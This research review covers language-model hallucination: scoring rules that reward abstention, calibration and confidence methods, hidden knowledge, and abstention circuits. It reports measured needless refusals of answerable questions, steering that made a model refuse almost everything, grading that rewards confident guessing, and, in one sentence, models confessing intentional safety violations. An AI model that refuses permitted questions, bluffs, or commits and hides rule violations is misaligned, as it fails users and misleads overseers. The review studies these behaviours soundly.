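Some Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Students taking these exams know the rule, but testers of language models have mostly applied penalties afterwards without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how the test will score errors and abstentions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often enough for L = 9 will abstain too often for L = 1, so no single model can do best at both unless it is always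 right. Stating the penalty in the question allows one model to adapt to each value.

### Testing stated rules on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree. It returns the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't.

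The table gives results without the consistency check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracies and net scores.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Correct, told to guess | Average score, L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
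| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under stated rules, the check improved every model's score at every nonzero penalty. At zero penalty, the instructions were to guess, which made abstaining pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. That prompt also improved every model's score, but the gains were small.

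Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without any check. At L = 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one.

However, they did not abstain nearly enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's attempted answers were wrong, although under the stated rule it should have answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

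### Changing the payoffs in a prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that asks for a confidence score, announces payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five norms, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Whenever a model declined a question, the researchers made it guess, to see whether it had been right to decline.

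On PopQA, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and still answered 81% of those it would have got right. For Meta's small Llama 3 8B, the full prompt reduced the share of questions answered from 96% to 45%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 68% to 52%. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked much worse on Llama, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

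The prompt clearly helped, but the models were not calculating expected scores. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points, a model maximizing its expected score would have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Yet the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points lowered that share to 28.5%. At that reward, abstaining earns more points than a correct answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama, the list of norms improved the choice of which questions to decline more than the point values did.

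A model told about a penalty may therefore abstain more often without following the threshold that the penalty implies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests stated scoring rules on open models, is named for this distinction.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention during training, so that users don't have to ask for it. In a method called R-Tuning, they identify which questions a model gets wrong and fine-tune it to decline them. Yang and colleagues' honesty training, described earlier, works similarly. Both methods require the correct answer to every training question.

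In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) compared this kind of training with a version that needs no correct answers. For each question, they averaged the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. If the average was low, they trained the model to reply "I'm not sure"; otherwise, they trained it to repeat its answer. They tested both versions on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using PopQA and TriviaQA questions about people and things that had not come up in training.

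For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 14.9% with correct answers as a guide, and to 16.4% without them. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 66.0% to 21.8% with them and 18.5% without. Asaria and colleagues could not detect a difference between the two versions on any of the six models, though with 700 test questions they could have missed a small one. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers with no abstentions brought no consistent improvement.

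As in Becker and colleagues' experiment, false answers became rarer although the models had learned no new facts, and the models again gave far fewer correct answers. After training without correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 38% of the questions and Qwen3-4B only 9%. If the models answered nearly everything before this training, Llama's correct answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 32%, and Qwen's from about 34% to 7%. The models had made most of the remaining errors with high confidence, and a method based on a model's own doubt cannot catch such errors.

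### Objections and replies

Theorem 1 concerns pretrained models, while the public mostly uses post-trained ones. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and they reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their account of post-trained models therefore depends on their argument about tests, for which the evidence is less direct. Their survey shows how benchmarks award points, and their experiment shows which rules would favour a consistency check. Neither shows that a laboratory released a more error-prone model because of its benchmark scores, or that a model developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

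OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, so better knowledge alone would not remove the need to change the tests. It also rejects the idea that only larger models can be intelligent enough to avoid hallucinating. Search does not remove the incentive to guess either, since a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains from guessing under right-or-wrong grading.

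People who ask a chatbot a question also rarely say how much a wrong answer would matter. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use. Such a test could check whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be, and recognises, for example, that a wrong weight limit for a lift matters more than a wrong guess at an acronym. But the testers would then have to agree on how bad each error is, which they can avoid by stating a rule. Success under open rubrics would show that a model can adjust its caution when told to, but not how cautious it is without instructions.

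Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained is also crude, because a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues agree, and claim only that their three categories are better than the usual two.

The most serious problem is that a penalty works as intended only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 80% when the true figure is 60%. At L = 3 it will answer, because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but it will lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues reply that open rubrics at least make overconfidence visible, as the negative scores on SimpleQA did, and that testers can track it by comparing error rates across thresholds. But detecting overconfidence does not correct it, because if a model has the same confidence in some errors as in its correct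 answers, no penalty can remove those errors without also removing correct answers.

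## The view that models cannot reliably tell their errors from their knowledge

Yona and colleagues, at Google and Tel Aviv University, think that models are too confident in many of their errors for confidence to distinguish those errors from correct answers. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly because they hold more facts, and much less because they have become better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. They infer this from how current models behave and do not measure the two contributions separately. They also conjecture that models may be unable to tell errors from correct answers well enough to remove the errors without discarding many correct answers.

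The conjecture is about short factual questions that models answer without consulting outside sources. Testing it requires a confidence score for each answer, which researchers can get in several ways.

### Asking a model to grade itself

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed two such scores at Anthropic. For one, called P(True), they sampled the model's answer to a question, then showed the model that answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to "(A)" as its confidence. On short questions, the method worked better when the prompt also listed several other answers sampled from the model.

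Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was reasonably well calibrated when given a few examples. The answers it rated as more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often than its answers overall. But models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible.

The other score, P(IK), estimates whether the model knows the answer before it gives one ("IK" stands for "I know"). Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and fine-tuned the model to predict the label. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model.

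| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model that had learned to predict its success at trivia was only a little better than chance at predicting its success on some unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than what a particular model knows. When they compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data, each predicted its own knowledge only somewhat better than the other's.

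### Semantic entropy

A model's uncertainty also shows when its answer changes from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called semantic entropy, which needs no training examples. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model checks. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go into the same group.
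3. Compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the answers that fall into group i.

Here are three examples with invented counts.

| Question | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | 0 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| What does the STARD10 protein do? | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |

For sotorasib, the sum is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67. Grouping matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If all ten answers about France were worded differently, the entropy computed from their exact words would be ln 10, or 2.30, even though all ten stated the same fact.

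Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. For longer texts, a program split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4. Semantic entropy worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

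Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model names Lincoln as the first president in all ten answers, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a model that always names Washington.

Farquhar and colleagues considered their AUROC of 0.79 good news because it suggested that models contain more information about their own ignorance than Kadavath and colleagues had found. Yona and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of a deficit. Which reading is right depends on how the score is used. An AUROC of 0.79 is useful for choosing which answers to check, but much less so for removing nearly all the errors.

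### The cost of abstaining

Yona and colleagues found that AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods, models and realistic factual tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

To find out what such figures mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, which gave an AUROC of 0.71. The simulated model abstained whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they raised until the model answered only 5% of all questions wrongly. At that threshold, it discarded 52% of its right answers. The table converts their results into counts per 1,000 questions, starting from 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones.

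| AUROC | Valid answers discarded | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 540 | 50 | about 8% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 712 | 50 | under 7% |

The last column matters because the 5% target is a share of all questions asked, while a user sees only the questions that the model answers. At an AUROC of 0.71, about one in eight of those answers is still wrong. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers given, the model would have to discard far more of its valid answers, about 97% with the score distributions in Yona and colleagues' appendix.

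The share of right answers lost also depends on the shape of the distributions, which AUROC does not capture. Suppose a different signal gave 42% of the wrong answers a confidence of zero and every other answer the same higher score. Its AUROC would also be 0.71. A model could use it to cut wrong answers from 250 to 145 without losing any right ones, but cutting them to 50 would mean discarding about 66% of the right answers. For this reason, Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of errors against valid answers. The 52% figure therefore illustrates a typical loss, and the loss for a particular model could be higher or lower.

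Better calibration would not reduce the loss from abstaining. Recalibration replaces each confidence score with the share of answers at that score that were correct. This changes the scores but not their order, so a model that abstains on its least confident answers still discards the same ones. Answers with the same confidence still have to be kept or discarded together. Yona and colleagues recalibrated their simulated scores until they were almost perfect, and the loss was still 52%.

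Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained to be a helpful assistant looked badly overconfident, but adjusting one setting, the temperature, largely fixed this on three tests. No such simple adjustment is known to repair poor discrimination.

Results from real models look much like the simulation. Yona and colleagues plotted published scores on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more cautious ones made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. No model came close to combining high accuracy with few errors.

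However, much of the AUROC evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. It shows what researchers could extract from those models but can't establish a permanent limit, especially as some newer models have very low hallucination rates. A better method might also find information that today's scores miss, since there is evidence that models sometimes encode correct answers that they don't output. Yona and colleagues agree that looking for such information is worthwhile but doubt that any internal signal of truth covers the whole long tail of facts.

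### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical proofs, including Kalai and Vempala's result on calibrated models. Two of the other proofs are broader, but neither establishes how often a real model will be wrong.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to every possible question. It counts a model as hallucinating if the model's answer to any question differs from the correct one. The proof numbers all possible questions and a set of models, which can include every current model at every stage of training. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question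 differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof therefore assumes that the truth can be any function a computer could calculate, including one built to contradict the models. But facts about the world, such as the city where Dante was born, don't depend on any model's output. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computing ability, which include most simple factual questions. They note that it doesn't apply to models that can consult an outside source of knowledge, and that a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates.

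Even where the theorem applies, a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still make errors extremely rarely. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. Both results can hold because some questions come up much more often than others. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

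Suzuki and colleagues conclude that developers should blame the data or the training method for the errors users see in practice. But their theorem doesn't show that enough data exists, and for long-tail facts there often isn't enough.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a model that sees a growing number of randomly chosen true statements and has to learn to produce new ones. It should eventually produce only true statements (consistency) and be able to produce all the true statements it hasn't seen (breadth). A model that only says "I am a language model" is truthful but has no breadth. They prove that for most collections of possible "languages", or sets of statements that might be the true ones, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both.

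Yona and colleagues say this theorem sets a critical hallucination rate, below which a model's output must become much less varied. But the theorem concerns which statements a model could ever produce, not how often it produces them. A model that states one falsehood in a billion answers fails the test of consistency, as does one that is wrong half the time.

The theorem also assumes that the model learns only from true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable collection of languages if it also sees false statements labelled as false. Post-training can supply some of these, so the result gives developers a reason to keep trying.

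### Confessing and giving up

Attempts to train models to admit their errors also support the conjecture. Yona and colleagues report that in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025), models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this ability did not carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error it doesn't internally represent as one.

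That explanation fits errors that a model makes with full confidence. A model that breaks a rule on purpose has information about what it did, but a model that sincerely gives a wrong date has no information that the date is wrong, so it can't confess the error. The explanation is less convincing for other errors, because semantic entropy shows that models often have some information about which answers are doubtful. Training may not have taught them to use it.

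Mathematics provides a partial counterexample. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to say "I don't know" when they were unlikely to solve a problem. Rewarding abstention more than an error but less than a success proved fragile on its own. In a test with a small maze-solving network, the network always took a safe exit when the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more, and almost never took it when the reward was 0.1. Once a network always does the same thing, the training signal that could change its behaviour almost disappears.

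Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with a different objective, in which c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model should avoid errors:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that stops solving problems altogether is still under strong pressure to start again.

On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all responses, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model lost roughly 15% of its correct answers but avoided 89% of its errors, a much better trade-off than in Yona and colleagues' simulation. At least a third of its remaining answers were still wrong.

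The result shows that training can make abstention much more selective, at least in mathematics. It would probably not work as well for facts. A model that works through a problem step by step can get stuck or notice that two methods disagree, and both are signs that its answer may be wrong. When it recalls a fact such as someone's birthday, it has no steps to check.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

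If a model can't separate its errors from its knowledge, it may still be able to say how sure it is. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty. The wording of each answer should match the model's internal confidence, which they measure by how often the model contradicts itself when someone asks again:

Internal confidence = 1 − (share of repeated answers that contradict the answer given)

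In the sotorasib example, four of the ten sampled answers contradicted the other six, so the majority answer has an internal confidence of 0.6. A second language model then estimates how likely to be true the answer would seem to a reader, based only on its wording. A flat statement might score close to 1, which is about 0.4 too high. An answer such as "It is probably this variant, but I'm not certain" might score about 0.6, which would be faithful to the internal confidence.

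This goal is easier to reach than factuality because it doesn't require the model to distinguish its correct answers from its errors, and everything needed to measure internal confidence is already in the model. It also preserves correct answers that would be lost by abstaining. Given 100 answers, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%, a cautious model would discard them all, while a faithful one would give them with a suitable hedge, so the reader would get the 60 correct ones. Yona and colleagues compare the faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

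Current models are poor at matching their wording to their confidence. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation between the two and 1 means a perfect match, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Teaching them to hedge is difficult because a fixed set of example answers soon goes out of date. If an example answer is "I don't know" but the model does know the fact, training on it teaches the model to express false doubt.

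Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, measured the model's confidence during training instead of using fixed examples. (Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and acting on the result.) The model gave a confidence score for each sentence it wrote, and training rewarded scores that matched its internal confidence, along with correct answers and good calibration. The model also predicted how close this match would be. When a response's scores matched better than average, an accurate prediction could double the weight of the match in the training signal.

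Liu and colleagues trained each model on only 2,000 PopQA questions and tested it on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. In a separate step, another language model rewrote the numerical scores as ordinary hedges. For the two open models, the table gives averages from before this rewriting. GPT-5 and Gemini received a special prompt to help them hedge faithfully. The Brier score is the average squared difference between internal confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

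| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
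| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

The trained models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully than much larger ones, and scores stayed high after the rewriting step. This is good evidence that developers can teach models to hedge faithfully. But the trained Llama was still wrong on most questions, and its Brier score was worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model can report its confidence accurately even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

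### Errors that hedging leaves in place

Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a false statement can stop counting as one if it is hedged. In their simulation, all 250 wrong answers would still reach the reader. Someone who reads that an event "probably" happened in 1962 may still write down 1962, and the hedge can easily get lost when the answer passes to someone else.

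Whether hedging helps therefore depends on how readers respond to it. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare hedges from their method with those from an earlier one, and most by far preferred the new hedges, finding them natural, varied and helpful. This preference doesn't show that the hedges stopped anyone from believing a false answer, and Liu and colleagues warn that better hedging is no substitute for verification.

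People may also prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging annoying. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful part of a text, such as a single date. They are more concerned that a model might learn to hedge based on superficial cues, such as a question mentioning something obscure, without using its internal confidence.

Confident errors are the harder problem. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that these errors occur consistently across models and tasks, and cites evidence that reasoning models can reinforce their mistakes when they reflect on them. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, the 50 wrong answers that remain at the strictest threshold are among those with the highest confidence, so a faithful model would state them with little or no hedging. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that, without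 outside help, only more knowledge can correct them.

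## The view that models know the answer but fail to say it

Some researchers think that when a model makes a confident error, its weights often contain the right answer, or its internal activity contains a sign of doubt, but this information gets lost as the model generates text. Such errors would not be "honest mistakes" in Yona and colleagues' sense. Where this view is correct, developers could remove errors by changing how a model answers, without enlarging it or giving it sources to consult.

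The view covers two situations that need separate evidence. A model may know the right answer and still give a wrong one, or it may not know the answer and guess despite an internal signal that it should abstain.

### Stored facts that models don't recall

The earlier figures on facts that frontier models have encoded but fail to recall come from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, then asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the article.

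Rare facts were harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least popular fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most popular fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also struggled with questions that reversed the order of the original text, but with four options to choose from, they did about as well or better on these than on ordinary questions.

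When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The questions needed no deduction, so this gap is good evidence that reasoning helps a model find stored facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two mechanisms. Generating extra tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. But asking for more reasoning does little. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, by just over 1%.

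Frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts, but a model that misses any one of the four questions about a fact is counted as not knowing it, so this share is not an error rate. The article text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The result doesn't extend to small models, in which missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

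### Hidden knowledge

A more direct test looks inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They collect many possible answers to a question, give each a score, and compare every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

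The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using the activity in the model's layers. The study's internal score comes from a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to predict from this activity whether an answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with an internal score than with any external one.

Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidate answers were two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

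| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| P(True), the model's own check of the answer | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it had never come up. The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

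For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. Sampling more answers would hardly help with these questions. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to the list.

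These figures support the idea of hidden knowledge, but when a model never produced the right answer, the probe still failed to rank that answer first about five times in six. Some of those failures may be due to a weak probe, but the model probably lacks many of the facts. The probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong for the same four kinds of question, so it may also have learned what makes an answer plausible, such as which record labels suit which kinds of artist. A related problem is that a probe might detect how hard a question is rather than which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing answers to the same question, which cannot be ranked by the question's difficulty.

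### Committing to the wrong first word

A model might also give a wrong answer because of how it picks its words. Under greedy decoding, it always outputs the most probable next token. A right answer can begin in several ways, which split its probability between them. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, and with rarer forms the total is about 50%. The model still gives the wrong answer, which begins with "Mos", because that token's probability is 31%, higher than that of any single form of the right answer.

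Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer. If the total was at least 20% and the model still answered wrongly, they called it a commitment failure. They put 3,000 trivia and search questions to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, all post-trained to follow instructions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Failures with a wrong first token |
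|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 114 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 |

Commitment failures make up a larger share of wrong answers in larger models, partly because those models make fewer other errors. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, other wrong answers fell from 2,158 to 879, but the number of commitment failures also nearly doubled.

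The 16–47% range overstates how often the models knew the answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token fitted the right answer but the later ones didn't, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". As Yeom and colleagues acknowledge, a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model knew the answer was Adam Smith. The cases in the last column, where the first token was already wrong, are clearer and make up 3–10% of wrong answers.

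In large models, even these cases rarely work like the cathedral example. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a single token typically held 99% of the right answer's probability, so other wordings added almost nothing, and the wrong token was still more probable. Pooling the different wordings before choosing corrected only 2.4% of the first-token failures in this model and 1.8% in the largest Qwen. It corrected 5.7% and 6.7% in the base versions of the two models, which had only been pretrained.

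The word "knowing" is also doubtful here. In Qwen3.5 9B's first-token failures, the right answer had an average probability of about 26%, compared with 44% for the wrong token. When the model answered correctly, the right answer averaged 79%. A model in this state has some information about the right answer but gives a wrong one a higher probability.

The finding about confidence is better supported. In first-token failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose with model size from 31% to 57% in the instruction-following Qwen models, but stayed near 30% in most base models. Post-training therefore seems to make large models more decisive, whether they are right or wrong. It doesn't seem to cause most commitment failures, because the largest base models had them in 40–42% of wrong answers, about as often as the instruction-following ones.

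### Signals that a model should not answer

Evidence for the second situation, an unused signal of doubt, comes from work on what determines whether a model answers a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

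They found one feature that was active mainly on known names, such as LeBron James, and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The second was even active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both patterns held across all four kinds of name.

Ferrando and colleagues changed the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's answers by altering these features. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, and could make it answer that it did not know about a famous player. Removing that feature's influence from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, though on average it reduced refusals only slightly. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the "unknown" feature weakened that attention. The effects were smaller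 in the two larger models the researchers tested.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude, in which a circuit that produces "I don't know" is active by default and a "known entity" feature switches it off when the model recognises a name. They suspect that hallucinations often occur when the feature switches off the circuit by mistake. This could easily happen when a model recognises a university's name but has never learned its founding year, because the feature responds to the name, not the fact.

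Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model answers even when it has a signal that it shouldn't. They used questions with no definite answer, and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model produced its first token, they computed a margin:

The margin is the highest score of any token that begins an answer minus the highest score of any token that begins an admission such as "I don't know".

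A positive margin means the model favors answering. The margin's sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every MLP layer and attention head (a part that moves information between tokens). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to open and, separately, to close, and noted which ones resisted. The parts with resistant gates made up about 5% of a typical model. Those that promoted answering tended to come earlier in the network. Those that promoted abstention tended to come later, and their effect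 was often too weak to reverse the decision.

The table shows the results of amplifying the output of these parts by up to three times, as reported by Nguyen and colleagues. It also includes a small classifier they trained to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. They report the classifier's accuracy and its rate of needless refusals. Its rate of unsupported answers can be calculated from these two numbers if half the questions were unanswerable, as their other figures imply.

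| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Amplify parts that promote answering | 42% | 21% |
| Amplify parts that promote abstention | 20% | 42% |
| Use the trained classifier | about 25% | 13% |

Amplification reduced one kind of error but increased the other, much as changing a confidence threshold would. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals, but amplifying the abstention parts a thousandfold still left many unsupported answers. The classifier reduced both kinds of error and raised accuracy from 69% to 81%, so the circuit does contain information that the models do not use. However, most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals.

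The two kinds of part don't work as simply as their labels suggest. When the researchers disabled the parts that promote answering, the models answered more often and became much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* supports the broader point, reporting that in Llama 3.1 8B, the signal of whether a question has an answer is separate from the model's tendency to abstain.

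None of these experiments covers the sharpest point of dispute with Yona and colleagues, which is a model's errors about subjects it knows well. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, and the features in Gemma indicate whether a name is familiar. Neither would necessarily reveal that a model has the wrong date for a familiar person.

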